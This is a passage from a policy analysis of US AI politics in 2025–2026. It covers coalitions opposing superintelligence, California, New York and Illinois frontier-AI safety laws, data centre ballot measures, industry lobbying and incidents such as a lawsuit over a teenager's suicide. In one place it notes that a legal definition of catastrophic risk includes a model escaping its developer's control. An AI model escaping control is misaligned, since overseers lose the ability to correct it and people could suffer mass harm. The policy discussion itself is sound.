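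A campaign against superintelligence could also appeal to people outside both camps. Steinhauser told Woolf that many evangelicals object to AI because they believe God gave humans a special place that nothing else should take. Joe Allen, a writer who works with Bannon, calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. Both objections are reasons to oppose superintelligence itself, and neither is about present harm or requires a belief that AI will kill everyone. A campaign about hiring tools and deepfakes would appeal to these people less.

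The results so far are modest. The main federal bills of 2026 rely on audits, reports and emergency orders rather than a prohibition. Public attention did not visibly rise either, since hardly anyone named computers or technology as the country's top problem in Gallup's polls over the following year. Signing the statement required almost nothing of people, while a ban on superintelligence would require far more of a government than a reporting rule. The statement therefore shows that a very mixed group can agree on a narrow demand about advanced AI, but not that such a group can get it enacted.

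### Who helped to pass the state laws?

State legislatures have come closest to turning worry about catastrophe into law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties in the three newer laws.

| Bill | Outcome | Main duties for developers of the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, outside audits |
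| SB 53, California | Signed in September 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in December 2025, in effect from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed in July 2026, in effect from January 2027 | Similar to the above, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

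These laws bear on advanced AI risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for instance, includes a model escaping its developer's control and causing mass casualties or at least $1 billion of damage. If the federal ban had become law in July 2025, states would have had far less room to pass such laws. This is the broad coalition's strongest claim to have helped with catastrophic risk, even though most of its members were defending something else.

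Groups concerned with present harms also backed the California bills directly. The official sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety's political arm; Encode Justice, a youth group that started out opposing biased algorithms in the courts; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it.

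A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which had nearly the same sponsors. Encode and the economic group returned, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety. The governor and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, were also the same. So a broader coalition can't explain why the second bill became law.

SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they are doing and report what goes wrong, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut down their models and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care. Newsom had meanwhile commissioned an expert report that recommended more transparency, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. The simplest explanation for SB 53's success is that Wiener asked for less. Similarly, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

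Support from these groups may still have been necessary, because a bill backed only by people worried about extinction might have failed earlier. But SB 1047 had already passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, so it did not lack votes in the legislature. Better evidence that these groups mattered would be a legislator who opposed a bill about catastrophe until a union or a parents' group asked them to support it. Sponsor lists don't record whether a bill's supporters changed anyone's mind.

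Addressing both kinds of harm in one bill can also add opponents. In 2024 California legislators considered a separate bill against discrimination by AI, which would have affected businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed it, including the health insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating app Bumble and the drug maker Pfizer. SB 1047 did not face that kind of opposition. The discrimination bill failed, and a bill combining it with SB 1047 would probably have drawn the same opponents.

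Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, after xAI and the US Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Two months later, Illinois added audits for the largest AI developers. A law covering a few AI companies has fewer opponents than one covering every employer and bank, so campaigners have a practical reason to write separate bills even when they campaign together.

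### A vote about water and electricity

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures about data centres in ten US states on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against the data centres almost every time. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

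No other campaign about AI's present harms has won so many public votes in a day, so it should be the easiest place to see whether concern about one harm carries over to others. The reasons people gave would apply just as well to an aluminium smelter, and don't require an opinion about what the computers are for. A company could build its own power plant, recycle its water and meet every other objection without making its models any safer. Similarly, the nuclear test ban moved explosions underground but left the weapons in place.

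The attention does not seem to have spread to advanced AI at the national level either. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the autumn campaign. In late September, some people were warning Congress of an existential threat, but the only step it could plausibly take before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026). Legislators responded to the AI problem that data centres had put on the agenda.

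The votes might unintentionally slow the development of advanced AI, since developers need data centres to train large models. But a few dozen towns can't slow it much, because a company with ten suitable sites can be refused at four and still build on one of the other six, perhaps at a higher price. Refusals would have to spread much further to limit total computing power.

Spillover could also have happened among voters without reaching Congress. Researchers could look for it by asking people to name AI's dangers before and after the campaign, both in towns that voted and in similar towns that did not. If mentions of loss of control increased only in the towns that voted, the local campaign would have made people think about it. The election results can't show this because people were voting only on a building.

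### What else changed at the same time

To credit these victories to the coalition's breadth, one has to separate its effect from that of party politics. The 2025 ban failed partly because populist Republicans were already at odds with the party's technology investors over immigration and other matters. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so if the next Congress passes a law on advanced AI in 2027, the change of majority will be an obvious explanation, whatever the coalition's makeup by then.

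Company lobbying also changed. In August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, among others, pledged $200 million to two political funds that would oppose politicians sceptical of AI. One of the funds made Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, its main target. An alliance could therefore grow broader but win less because its opponents were spending more, or win more because a company such as Anthropic had switched sides on a bill.

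Incidents may matter most, and they can help either camp. On the day the companies announced their pledge, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. His father testified to Congress the next month. The case gave child-safety campaigners a story they could not have got by building a coalition.

Trahan, a Democratic legislator, has been unusually direct about why she acted on catastrophic risk. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state laws. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with remarkable hacking abilities, had motivated her to support it.
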